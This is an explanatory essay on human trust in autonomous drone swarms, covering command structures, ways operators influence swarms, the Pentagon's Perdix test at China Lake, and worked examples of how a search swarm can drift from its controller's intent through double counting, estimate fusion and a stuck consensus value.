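# Human trust in autonomous drone swarms and the risk that a swarm departs from its controller's intent

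## What a drone swarm is, and what it means to trust one

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another. A person, called the operator, commands and monitors the swarm as a whole rather than directing each aircraft. For example, an operator might outline a stretch of forest on a map and order fifty drones to search it for a missing walker. The drones exchange positions and findings by radio, divide the forest among themselves, and divide it again when one runs low on power. This lets one person direct far more aircraft than they could pilot, and the search continues if a few aircraft fail.

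The same arrangement causes worry because the operator chooses the task but not how the drones carry it out, and may learn how only by watching. If the swarm does something the operator did not intend, the operator may have been unable to foresee it, and an engineer who examines the drones afterwards may find that each one worked as designed. The question of trust in swarms is whether a person should rely on such a group, and on what grounds.

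### Swarms, light shows and large fleets

The field has no agreed definition of a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) propose a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of arms-control institutes, also defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination. She considers an attack with many aircraft that do not coordinate with one another at most a "proto-swarm". Experts also disagree about the minimum size, with some accepting two robots as a swarm and others requiring at least forty.

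Most drone light shows are not swarms, because the drones do not coordinate with one another. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions themselves. A large fleet in which every drone has its own pilot is not a swarm either, since any coordination takes place among the pilots. The organiser of a scripted show can check every flight path the day before, and then only has to trust each drone to follow its path. A swarm has no script that can be checked in this way. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an observer who does not know the algorithms will have trouble telling a scripted show from a swarm.

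Other writers define a swarm differently. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a short briefing from the audit office of the United States Congress, counts light shows among the simple missions that swarms can already fly. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, exclude light shows, teams of drones that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one person's control; they had seen no true swarm. They imagine a battle between two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator runs scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy. On the Red side, the drones assess the situation jointly, assign one drone to each target, and keep a shared picture of the battle even while the enemy jams their link to headquarters. Bates runs a company that sells software for keeping such a shared picture, so she has an interest in the strict definition. The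 contrast is still useful because the Red operator has the harder problem of trust. Red's drones make more decisions as a group, and they keep making them when jamming leaves the operator least able to see what they are doing.

### Four command structures

How well an operator can predict a swarm's behaviour depends a good deal on where in the group decisions are made. Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures. Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) had already listed them from most to least centralised.

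Under central control, one planner collects what all the drones sense and gives each drone its task. The operator can plan the swarm's behaviour in advance, and the planner quickly finds a good-enough solution. However, every report and order travels by radio, so the swarm needs a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy who jams those links or destroys the leading drone may cripple the whole group. Designers can limit the effect of losing the leader with a rule of succession. For example, the surviving drone with the lowest tail number might take over, provided it carries the equipment to lead.

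A hierarchy puts squad leaders between the top level and the individual drones. It is still fairly predictable, because tasks come from identifiable leaders, and it handles broken communications better than a single planner does. But orders must pass through each layer, which causes delays that grow with the size of the swarm. One expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the structure works best in small groups.

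In coordination by consensus, the drones have no leader and exchange values or votes until they agree. In an auction, for example, each drone could announce its distance from a new target, and the nearest would take the job. The method works over low-bandwidth links and has no single point of failure, but it may need several rounds to reach a good answer, and each drone contributes only what it knows locally. An operator can therefore know the auction's rules without knowing which drone will win.

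In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to its neighbours, as starlings do in a flock, rather than exchanging proposals with them. It can do this by observing them, without any radio messages. Scharre concludes that such swarms are immune to direct jamming of their communications (jamming of satellite navigation is a separate matter). They are also the hardest to predict. Engineers know what each drone can do, but the group shows what roboticists call emergent behaviour, which arises from the interactions between drones and is not written into any single drone's program.

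Swarms that coordinate by consensus or emergence are decentralised. They have no leader or central planner, and each drone chooses its actions using its own sensor data and what its neighbours transmit or do. Many roboticists use "swarm" only for these decentralised systems and class the centralised kinds as ordinary multi-robot systems.

In general, a swarm that resists jamming better is harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reach a similar conclusion when they rank control architectures, though their ranking is a relative judgement that holds all other conditions equal, and no one measured it on flying swarms. They allow an exception when every drone carries the same fixed library of behaviours. A decentralised swarm then becomes more predictable, because it can only do what is in the library. That advantage lasts until the swarm meets a situation for which the library has no suitable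 behaviour.

A single swarm can mix structures, using consensus to share data and a leader to choose the route. Scharre's ideal swarm would switch between structures in flight, using bandwidth when it is available and falling back on local decisions when it is not. This makes sense for the mission, but the swarm would become less predictable just as the operator's link for watching it fails.

### How an operator influences a swarm

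A person cannot pilot a hundred drones at once, and trying would defeat the purpose of having a swarm. Verbruggen, drawing on a survey of the robotics literature, describes four ways an operator can influence a swarm instead.

- Switching behaviours. The operator selects a pre-programmed group behaviour, or play, such as "search this area" or "surround that building", and the drones work out the details. Verbruggen expected this to be the most common method on the battlefield. Her reservation is that a playbook reflects the intentions of the people who designed it, and the operator can only choose from what they foresaw.
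- Changing parameters. The operator adjusts a number in the algorithm that every drone runs, such as the minimum distance between neighbours. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, gave 51 people a simulated search for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. Each participant had one slider, which set the radius of a ring of searching drones anywhere between 1 and 10 kilometres. A wide ring moved faster and covered more ground, while a narrow one detected survivors more reliably. Few swarms have a parameter with effects that clear, and engineers mostly set parameters during development because the results are hard to foresee.
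- Steering selected drones. The operator pilots one drone or a few, and the rest respond to their movements or signals. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, recommend this for short periods, when a person wants to lead the group in a chosen direction. Continuous steering needs a link with little delay and constant updates on the state of the swarm.
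- Altering the environment, usually a virtual one. The operator places simulated objects on the drones' shared map, and the drones react as if the objects were there: a "pheromone" that marks ground as worth exploring or not, say, or an imaginary predator that drives them away. The method demands a close understanding of how the swarm will respond, and Verbruggen judges it less suitable for novices.

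All four can be combined with limits on where and when the swarm operates. Planners for the American Perdix swarm first asked for a flight plan for each drone but had to accept a box of airspace in which the drones would choose their own paths. A box restricts where the swarm can go wrong but gives the operator little influence over what happens inside it.

### Intent and trust

An operator's instructions matter only as a means to some result. Intent is the result the controller wants, together with the limits the controller takes for granted. The controller may be the operator or the commander, whose purpose the mission serves, and these are often different people. An order can leave much of this intent unstated. Scharre, writing about the paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy in 1944, gives an example of simple guidance that can convey a commander's intent: "run to the sounds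 of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Taken literally, this includes the farmer in the next field, but a soldier understands that the farmer is not a target.

Machines depend far more on explicit instructions than people do. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Robots could go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary".

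A loss of intent occurs when a swarm's collective action departs from the controller's intent, whether or not any drone has malfunctioned. The phrase is a description, not a standard technical term. Policy writers more often discuss human control, which Verbruggen, following the campaign group Article 36, treats as the means of achieving a commander's intent. The distinction is useful because control is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving that intent. A swarm that has lost contact with its operator may still complete exactly the search the commander wanted. An operator with a perfect link may select a play that does something slightly different from what its name suggested, and the swarm will carry out that play as designed.

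Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the swarm when they cannot check everything it does. Williams and colleagues describe it as a supervisor's willingness to hand over responsibility for a task. Trustworthiness is how far the swarm does what people rely on it to do, and trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. More trust is therefore not always better, and persuading operators to trust a poor swarm would do harm.

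People can trust an autonomous system too much or too little. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, argues that people may over-trust a system that has wide freedom to act but little ability to cope alone, and that they under-use a capable system if they allow it too little freedom. Two invented cases show what this could look like with a search swarm. In the first, the map on the operator's screen turns green as the drones pass over a forest, and the operator trusts it too much and declares the area clear. The drones' cameras cannot see through the thickest trees, and the missing walker is lying under them. In the second, the swarm splits in two at a hill to search both slopes at once. The operator takes this for a fault and orders the drones back together, so the search takes longer because the operator trusted the swarm too little.

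Trust also changes with experience, and it may fall faster than it rises. Williams and colleagues start from earlier findings that some people's trust is "quick to lose, slow to gain". In their model, a person's trust at the next moment is a weighted sum of their present trust and the system's latest performance, plus a term for environmental conditions. The weights depend on whether performance was above or below a threshold, so a bad result can lower trust by more than an equally good one restores it. One visible failure could therefore leave such a person trusting the swarm too little long after it had begun to work well again.

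### Why a swarm is harder to trust than one drone

Krause reports that the British Ministry of Defence hopes to build trust in autonomous systems through an understanding of the technology, predictable behaviour, familiarity and attention to context. The first two are hard to achieve with a swarm. When a single drone turns left unexpectedly, an engineer can search its log for the sensor reading and the rule that produced the turn, though machine learning can make even this difficult because its designers may be unable to explain a particular output. A swarm's turn may not be traceable to one reading or rule, because it results from each drone adjusting to its neighbours while they adjust to it.

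Even a very simple group of drones can behave in a way that none of their programs specifies. Saffre and colleagues describe two drones that hover 100 metres apart and are told to stay 50 metres apart. Both cruise at 10 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at 10 metres per second squared. They fly towards each other and start braking when the gap reaches 50 metres. Each travels another 5 metres before stopping, which leaves them 40 metres apart and too close. They accelerate away, overshoot again, and stop at 60 metres. They then swing between 40 and 60 metres indefinitely. If their acceleration is halved, they swing between 30 and 70 metres. A designer can fix this fault by making the drones brake earlier, but must first notice the swinging, which isn't written into either drone's program.

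Testing each drone on its own cannot establish how the group will behave, partly because the number of possible interactions and states grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. If each drone can be in any of five states, such as searching or returning to base, ten drones can be in nearly ten million combinations of states. Engineers call this growth in combinations state-space explosion.

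The operator sees only part of what the swarm is doing. Live updates from every drone would take more bandwidth than a large swarm usually has, and reports passed through a leader arrive late. Operators tend to judge a swarm by its appearance, such as how tightly it holds together, but Verbruggen notes that appearance does not always indicate how well the swarm is performing. In a consensus swarm, people cannot readily perceive the local exchanges while agreement is forming, so an operator may be unable to tell whether the swarm is partway to a good decision or stuck.

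Operators control a swarm as indirectly as they observe it. Verbruggen points out that the swarm is an abstraction and only the drones physically exist, so strictly speaking an operator cannot command the swarm. The operator changes a parameter or moves a leader, each drone responds to that and to the other drones, and a group behaviour follows. Even when a play appears on the screen as a single button, programmers usually built it by repeatedly adjusting the rules for individual drones and running the experiment until the group did roughly what they wanted. The effect of a command also depends on what the swarm is doing when it arrives. Repeated orders to regroup can break up a half-scattered swarm further, and sometimes the operator does better to wait, a finding that researchers call neglect benevolence.

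However, a swarm has one advantage over a single drone. If one aircraft is lost, others can take over its work and the mission can continue. An operator may therefore have good reason to trust a swarm to finish a search, but much less reason to trust how it will do so. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that machines that coordinate among themselves can remain under human control, but that this control has to apply to the swarm as a whole rather than to each drone. They concede that there is still no general method for explaining how the rules for one drone produce the behaviour of the group.

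## The Perdix programme

Perdix is a small, expendable drone that the United States Department of Defense developed from 2013 and flew in swarms of up to about a hundred. Its makers claimed that the swarm had no leader and that operators could still predict what it would do. Leaderless swarms are usually harder to predict, so Perdix is a useful case for examining how designers might try to make one predictable, and how much evidence its makers offered for their claims.

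### From student design to fighter aircraft

Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced the original design. Tao recalls in *The 550 mph Firefly* that they worked at Beaver Works, which MIT runs with Lincoln Laboratory, its defence research centre. Between 2010 and 2012 they had a commission for a small expendable drone that a full-sized aircraft could release. *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2016) describes such an aircraft. It weighs 220 grams and fits into a canister made for flares, the burning decoys that pilots fire to mislead heat-seeking missiles. A jet ejects it at about 80 per cent of the speed of sound, a streamer slows its fall to roughly 40 metres per second, then a protective case opens and the wings unfold. Tao and Hansman estimated that it could fly level for 45 minutes at 30,000 feet.

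Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory adapted the students' drone for military use in 2013. The programme belonged to the Strategic Capabilities Office, a once-secret part of the Pentagon directed by William Roper. The engineers used commercial components and 3D printing, and produced a new generation every six or seven months. In an interview for Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* (2017), Roper admitted that the early versions had been less successful. Many never made radio contact after their release, or the cold destroyed them. A Perdix has to start its computer and work out which way up it is while it falls. Because commercial parts vary, each drone also has to adjust to its own small differences, such as in weight.

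The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* (January 2017) dates the first drop to September 2014, when the Air Force Test Pilot School released drones from the flare canisters of F-16 fighters at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Air Force Magazine* puts the first tests there in 2015. In September 2015 the military flew 90 Perdix missions to watch land and sea during an exercise in Alaska, including one with a swarm of 20 drones. By the start of 2017 more than 670 Perdix drones had flown.

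The sixth generation, which flew in the largest test, had a body 6.5 inches (17 centimetres) long and a wingspan of 11.8 inches (30 centimetres). It weighed 290 grams, flew at 40 to 60 knots or more (about 75 to 110 kilometres an hour), and stayed up for a little over 20 minutes. An operator who gives such a swarm a poor order has only that long to notice and correct it.

### The test at China Lake

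On 26 October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released a swarm of Perdix drones over China Lake, a Navy test range in the Californian desert. The Department of Defense (2017) reported 103 drones in its press release announcing the test. The team counted 104 during the drop, which a television crew recorded for 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*. By either count, the swarm was more than three times the size of any earlier Perdix swarm.

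People on the ground gave the swarm an area of three square miles to patrol and left the drones to work out how. Roper explained the method with a smaller group of eight, whose movements he could show on a screen. In CBS News' *Preview* of the broadcast, he describes their order as "as a team go fly down the road". The drones then divided the work among themselves, and while doing so each radioed its position and activity to the others many times a second. Roper wanted them to settle quickly on a good enough arrangement and then start the task, and he said they did this faster than a person could.

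The Pentagon credits the swarm with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing. The division of the road among eight drones is an example of collective decision-making. The announcement does not define adaptive formation flying, though the television pictures show the drones drawing into a tighter group as they descend. Self-healing means that the swarm adjusts to the loss of a member. Air Force Magazine reports that the team tested this by removing a drone from a group in flight and checking whether the others noticed and passed the news on. The team also checked whether the swarm would recognise a returning drone and give it a share of the mission again.

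This was a sensible way to test a group, but it covers only one kind of failure, in which a drone leaves the swarm and its neighbours stop receiving its signals. Roper did not mention testing what happens when a drone stays in the swarm but transmits a wrong position, giving its neighbours false information to act on.

Roper said that everything "appeared to work according to plan" and that more than 90 per cent of the drones had survived deployment. The team could also send a kill signal from the ground to any drone that had not responded for 60 seconds. At 60 knots, a drone covers 1.85 kilometres in that time. The signal could remove an unresponsive drone only if its receiver still worked, and it did not address the case in which every drone responded promptly but the swarm carried out the wrong task.

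### What the Pentagon did not publish

The published figures do not give a failure rate. Roper's 90 per cent is a rough lower limit, and it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. If 103 is the number of drones that the jets released, as many as ten may have been lost in the drop and as few as 93 may have flown. If 103 is the number that flew, the jets may have released up to 114. Neither estimate includes drones that survived the drop and failed later.

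A month before the test, Roper told Defense One (2016) that his office would need "a lot of airdrops" before it could give the Air Force a reliability rating. If the rating was not high, he said, Perdix would be a poor match for a critical mission in which the Air Force had to find a target quickly. The Pentagon declared the test a success in January 2017, eleven weeks after it took place. The announcement said that the test had confirmed the design's reliability at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, but it did not give a rating. Roper's team was still working through the data eight months after the test.

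The Pentagon did not describe the decision algorithm either. Roper's "good enough" implies some measure for comparing ways to divide the work, such as the time each takes or the ground it leaves uncovered, and a programmer must have chosen that measure. Without knowing the measure, an outsider cannot tell which divisions the swarm would accept or what it would give up to reach one quickly.

The Pentagon claimed that the operators could predict the swarm's behaviour, but the public accounts of China Lake contain no measurements of the operators. The team could have tested the claim simply by asking the operators to mark on a map, before each flight, where they expected the drones to go, and then comparing the marks with the actual tracks. During the same flights, the team could also have measured how far the operators were willing to rely on the swarm and whether that reliance matched its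 performance.

Almost everything public about Perdix comes from the office that built it. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticised the broadcast as closer to advertising than to journalism. That is a little harsh, since Roper allowed cameras to film a test that could have failed. But a single filmed success can't show how often the swarm would succeed. Verbruggen cautions more generally that outdoor swarm demonstrations tend to assume good communications and simplify the surroundings. The Pentagon did not say whether anyone tried to jam the drones' radios at China Lake.

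### A collective organism and a playbook

The Pentagon described Perdix in two ways that suggest different relations between the operator and the swarm. In the press release, Roper called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making". He said every drone communicated with every other, so the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left. The Strategic Capabilities Office repeated the idea of a distributed brain in its fact sheet but also compared the operator to a sports coach. The operator calls a play, such as surveying a field, and the drones decide how best to run it. The office added that because "Perdix cannot change their plays, operators can predict the swarm's behavior".

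The "brain" is a metaphor, since each drone carries its own processor and the drones share only messages. Roper described drones that exchange reports until they settle on an arrangement. That fits coordination by consensus better than the flocking of starlings, though without the algorithm this is a guess. The word "organism" may also suggest that the swarm forms its own purposes, but nothing in the test supports that. Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* concluded that the drones appeared to be autonomous only in where they flew.

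The two descriptions are compatible if the operator chooses what the swarm attempts and the drones decide together how to do it. But then the promise of predictability is too broad. If the play is fixed, the swarm will not leave its task to follow a passing lorry, unless the play includes following lorries. The operator still may not be able to predict the rest of the swarm's behaviour, because the office has just said that the drones choose how to run the play.

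Suppose an operator orders a Perdix swarm to survey a field because the commander wants to know whether anyone is hiding there. The operator can be confident that the drones will go to the field and film it, but may not know which side they will approach from, how low they will fly, or whether they will turn over the farmhouse next door. If the commander also wants the people in the field not to notice, these details decide whether the mission succeeds. If the programmers wrote the play to cover ground as fast as possible, the swarm will send all its drones over the field at once. The commander will not get the intended result, even though the play has not changed and no drone has malfunctioned.

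So a fixed play protects the controller's intent against one danger, that the swarm might substitute a different task. An operator who knows that only ten tasks are possible can learn and practise all ten, and recognise when the swarm is doing the wrong one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli saw this advantage in a fixed library of behaviours.

The comparison with a coach is incomplete because players know that a play is meant to score, and a good coach expects them to try something else if the other team blocks the planned pass. Perdix drones can change how they run a play but cannot drop it when it no longer serves its purpose. If the person they are looking for has already left the field, they go on surveying it. Because the drones may not change the play, the operator is responsible for noticing that it has become the wrong one and calling another, which requires a working link and a clear enough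 view of what the swarm has found. The Pentagon did not publish what the operators' display showed or how quickly they could switch plays.

### Whose intent a play carries

Verbruggen's objection that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions is broader, because it applies even when the swarm runs the play perfectly and nothing unexpected happens. She also considers playbooks a tactical weakness because they restrict what an operator can do when the situation changes during a mission.

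Verbruggen illustrates how much the design of controls matters with a comparison of two American air-defence systems from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). Before each deployment of Aegis, a naval system, commanders write a doctrine that sets out its permitted modes and limits how the crew can use it in specific situations. A person must also insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Operators of Patriot, a land-based system, choose from several pre-programmed modes on a display, so they have much less room to fit its behaviour to the mission. On this reading, Aegis is meant to capture the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of the people who designed and tested it.

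Perdix, as its makers described it, looks more like Patriot. A laboratory team decides what "survey a field" will mean, and months later an operator selects that task from a list with a specific field and concern in mind. The operator may not know what the team assumed about trees, bystanders or the need for secrecy.

The two systems differ in degree, however. Aegis commanders must also express their wishes through settings that engineers provided, and they cannot write a rule about something the system cannot detect. Perdix operators had some freedom too, since they could tell the swarm which area to patrol. A play conveys more of the operator's intent when the operator also draws a boundary for it. The comparison rests on an expert's reading of how each system works, not on a measurement of how often either one did what its commander wanted. It still shows that commanders can build their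 intent into a machine before a mission, by writing rules for that mission, and need not rely entirely on the operator's choices during it.

The best reply to Verbruggen comes from China Lake. Roper told Air Force Magazine that the software for the swarm's final manoeuvre was not in the drones when his team arrived. The team saw a need for it there and programmed it within hours, and the drones then carried out the manoeuvre autonomously. He knew of no other system whose software people could change in the field. If plays can be written on site, the playbook need not be a fixed list from a distant laboratory. A commander who wants a field surveyed quietly could ask for a quiet version of the survey play that morning, and it would reflect the commander's intent much as an Aegis doctrine does.

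This reply shows that Verbruggen's objection applies only to playbooks that nobody can revise in time. But the programme's own specialists wrote the new manoeuvre. An ordinary squadron would have to write the play itself or explain what it wanted to a programmer, who might misunderstand. Engineers usually develop a group behaviour by repeated trial, and a few hours leave little time for that. Roper did not say what the manoeuvre was or how the team checked it before the flight.

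A new play also weakens the argument from predictability. Operators can predict a play partly because they have seen it before, and they have no such experience with one written three hours earlier. The more often a team rewrites the playbook to suit the commander, the less the operators' experience with earlier versions helps them. A fixed playbook becomes familiar but fits fewer situations. Perdix could in principle offer both kinds of play, but its makers would then have to tell operators which plays had a long record and which were new.

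Military certification also makes field programming harder. In *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a public event published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Roper's interviewer described aircraft that still run decades-old software because any change would invalidate their airworthiness certificate. Roper agreed, and said that some secret programmes had gone a decade without adopting new technology for fear of losing certification. He wants automated tests to replace much of the paperwork, and he runs a company that is attempting this. Regulators might treat a 290-gram expendable drone more lightly than a fighter, but a military service that let its units write new plays in the field would still need a quick way to check how the whole swarm would run them. A later section discusses this problem under testing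 and assurance.

### Humans in the loop

The Pentagon's announcement also addressed the worry that people might lose control altogether. According to the Department of Defense's paraphrase, Roper stressed that humans "will always be in the loop" in the future battle network, and that machines would help them make better decisions faster. A human is in the loop when a machine cannot complete certain decisions without a person. The statement covered the whole network and did not specify which decisions a Perdix operator would have to make.

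According to accounts of the test, the people on the ground chose the mission and could remove unresponsive drones. They did not help divide up the work, and could hardly have done so while the drones were exchanging messages many times a second. Roper presented this speed as an advantage. A person was therefore in the loop when the swarm received its task, but not while it decided how to perform it. This may be enough for an unarmed swarm on an empty range. It would be a weaker assurance for a swarm that could do harm by the way it performed its task, although the promise of a human in the loop is the same in both cases.

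Roper's later remarks were less absolute. At the 2024 event he discussed Avatar, a project his office ran in the same years, in which a pilot would direct a team of cheap drones. He said that artificial intelligence would make more and more of the decisions, and that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting would eventually become too short for a human to take part in. He still saw a place for a human in the loop "at least for the next chapter of history", because AI would be easy to deceive. These remarks concerned air combat in general, so they do not show that the Pentagon meant to remove the operator from Perdix. They do suggest that by 2024 Roper would have chosen a weaker word than "always".

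### What became of Perdix

In early 2017 the programme seemed close to military service. Roper had told Defense Daily in September 2016 that he would decide in about a year whether Perdix was ready for the Air Force (*DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*). The Strategic Capabilities Office was looking for companies that could build 1,000 drones within the year, and CBS reported that the military might field them in 2017. Roper said the Marine Corps, the Navy and special operations forces were also interested.

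The office was also designing a seventh generation, with "more advanced autonomy". Roper expected the designs to be complete by the end of summer 2017 and said that they might include software that teaches itself, though he would not say what he wanted Perdix to learn. Such software could have undermined the case for plays. An operator might still select "survey a field" from the same list, and the drones would still be unable to change that play. But if they had learned a new way of surveying since the last mission, the operator would be less able to predict from that mission what they would do.

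After that interview, there seems to have been no public announcement that a seventh generation flew, that a company delivered the 1,000 drones, or that the Air Force adopted Perdix. Roper said in 2024 that almost everything in the Strategic Capabilities Office had been classified and still was, and that handing a project to a military service normally took him three years or more, so the office may have dropped Perdix, passed its software to another project, or continued the work in secret. The idea of letting an operator choose from a list of group tactics continued publicly in the OFFSET trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with much larger and more varied playbooks.

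## How a search swarm can depart from its controller's intent

Public accounts of Perdix do not contain enough detail to trace a mistake from one drone's sensor to the behaviour of the whole group, so the mission described here is invented. A flood has cut off a valley where a minibus is missing. The rescue commander also worries that a damaged river crossing could collapse under the next car. An operator gives five drones a single order to find the vehicle and keep the crossing under watch. The swarm is decentralised, so the drones divide the work themselves. Drone 5 takes the crossing, and the other four split up the valley.

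The mission can go wrong in at least four ways, and only one requires a faulty drone. Engineers who build groups of robots face these problems in practice, but the numbers below are invented and small enough to check by hand.

### A sighting that comes back as confirmation

Drone 1 photographs a pale shape under trees beside a farm. Before the flight, the planners estimated a 10 per cent chance that the minibus was at the farm, which is odds of 1 to 9. The drone's image software reports a vehicle four times as often when one is present as when none is. This figure of 4 is called the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the drone multiplies the odds by it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31 per cent, which is high enough to justify a closer look at the farm but too low to end the search.

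Drone 1 radios its finding to drones 2 and 3. Each adds the finding to its own picture of the valley and later transmits that picture, so drone 1 receives two messages reporting evidence of a vehicle at the farm. If its software treats them as new and independent sightings, it multiplies the odds by 4 twice more, raising them to 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent, although no drone has observed the farm again. If the programmers wrote the search play to end at 80 per cent, all four searching drones now fly to the farm, leaving the rest of the valley unsearched. They may find only a horse trailer there.

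Engineers call this double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. According to Linköping University's lecture notes *Sensor Fusion* (2010), it happens when observations carry no tag, because a sensor's own reading can then return to it unrecognised. The error also spreads, and according to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), it eventually produces overconfident and wrong beliefs across the network. In the valley, drone 1 would send its 88 per cent back to drones 2 and 3, which could count it yet again.

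No drone malfunctioned. The operator would probably see a marker at the farm, labelled 88 per cent, with three drones listed as sources. That looks like good evidence, and three independent sightings would have justified the same figure. To notice the mistake, the operator would need to know how many times a camera had viewed the farm. A later section covers experiments with displays that might reveal this kind of information.

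The simplest remedy is to label every observation with the time and the drone that made it. Drone 1 would then recognise and ignore its own sighting when it came back. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for combining two drones' estimates, which is to multiply their probabilities and divide by the probability that follows from the data they share. In the valley, drones 1 and 2 both have odds of 4 to 9 and share all their data. Multiplying 4/9 by 4/9 and dividing by 4/9 leaves 4/9, so the probability stays at 31 per cent. If the software wrongly treats the planners' original odds of 1 to 9 as all that the drones share, it divides by 1/9 instead and gets 16/9, or 64 per cent.

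A drone can compress everything it has learned about the farm into one probability, but to divide out the common data it must also store labels recording where each piece came from. Funk and colleagues note that this can become cumbersome in a large network, and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) describes the computation as usually heavy. Five drones with a handful of sightings could easily store the labels, so this swarm should use them.

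Labels do not solve the whole problem, because separate observations can share a mistake. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that data streams may be correlated because they reuse the same map or prior assumption. The valley drones also share their image software. If that software mistakes horse trailers for minibuses, three cameras can produce separate, differently labelled sightings that all contain the same error, and the 88 per cent figure is again too high. A person looking at the photograph would add more independent evidence than a fourth drone with the same software. The textbook also recommends comparing a system's actual errors with its predicted errors, since a persistent mismatch may reveal a correlation that the designers overlooked.

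### Combining positions when the overlap is unknown

The drones also have to agree on where a vehicle is. Suppose drones 1 and 2 each estimate its position with a typical error of 20 metres. If the estimates are independent, averaging them reduces the error to about 14 metres. If drone 2 received its estimate from drone 1, averaging leaves the error at 20 metres. Without labels showing where each estimate came from, neither drone can distinguish the two cases.

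Covariance intersection is a method for this situation. It works with the variance of each estimate, which is the square of the typical error, or with a table of variances called a covariance matrix when the estimate has several dimensions. For a single dimension the rule is

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the two variances, P is the variance of the combined estimate, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to one, two estimates with a variance of 400 square metres combine into one with a variance of 400. The drones still claim an error of 20 metres, which is correct if one estimate is a copy and too cautious if they are independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that no other method gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates when nothing is known about how they are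 correlated. The result does not necessarily hold for three or more.

Merging reports too cautiously can also defeat the commander's purpose. A version of the same rule for probabilities would keep the twice-relayed sighting at 31 per cent. But it would also give 31 per cent if three drones had each made an independent sighting, when the correct figure would be 88 per cent. The swarm might then go on searching the valley after it had found the minibus.

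Funk and colleagues reduce this caution by using whatever the designers know. In one example, one estimate has a variance of 3 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and the other has 1 and 4. If errors in the two directions are independent, each direction can have its own weight. The method then keeps the better estimate in each direction and reaches variances of 1 and 1. With a single weight for both directions, the best compromise is about 1.6 and 1.5. In a simulation of 16 agents tracking 20 targets, separate weights reduced the average error by 33 per cent. That result comes from only 15 runs, and the agents knew their own positions perfectly, which drones in a flooded valley might not.

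### One drone that never updates

Before they divide the valley, the drones have to agree on where to centre the search. From its own map and sensor data, each works out a distance downstream from the crossing. Drones 1, 2, 3 and 5 start with 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilometres, and drone 4 starts with 10. They then reach a consensus by repeating a simple averaging rule:

x_i ← x_i + ε Σ(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is the drone's own value, x_j is a neighbour's value, the sum runs over the neighbours it can hear, and ε is a small step size. Each drone adds up the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, then changes its own value by a small fraction of the total. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) sets out a general theory of such procedures, including how they behave when links fail or messages are delayed.

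Suppose all five drones can hear one another and ε is 0.1. Drone 1 starts at 2, and the other drones' values exceed it by 2, 4, 6 and 8. These differences add up to 20, and drone 1 moves by one tenth of that, from 2 to 4. After one round the five values are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Every drone halves its distance from the average in each round, so the group soon settles at 6 kilometres. If the step size ε were 0.4 instead, drones 1 and 4 would swap their values of 2 and 10 every round and never settle.

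Now suppose the program that updates drone 4's value has frozen, but its radio keeps transmitting 10. The other four drones follow the rule correctly. Their average starts at 5 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10 in each round, reaching 8.3 after ten rounds and 9.4 after twenty. It can settle only at 10, because a working drone's value stops changing only when it equals the average of its neighbours' values. For the drone with the lowest value, this means all its neighbours must have the same value as it does. Drone 4 is one of those neighbours, so that value must be 10.

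If one drone's value freezes while the others keep averaging, that drone in effect becomes a leader that nobody chose. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes this as a basic limitation of the averaging rule and notes that researchers call such a drone a stubborn agent. An operator who steers a swarm through one selected drone relies on the same effect.

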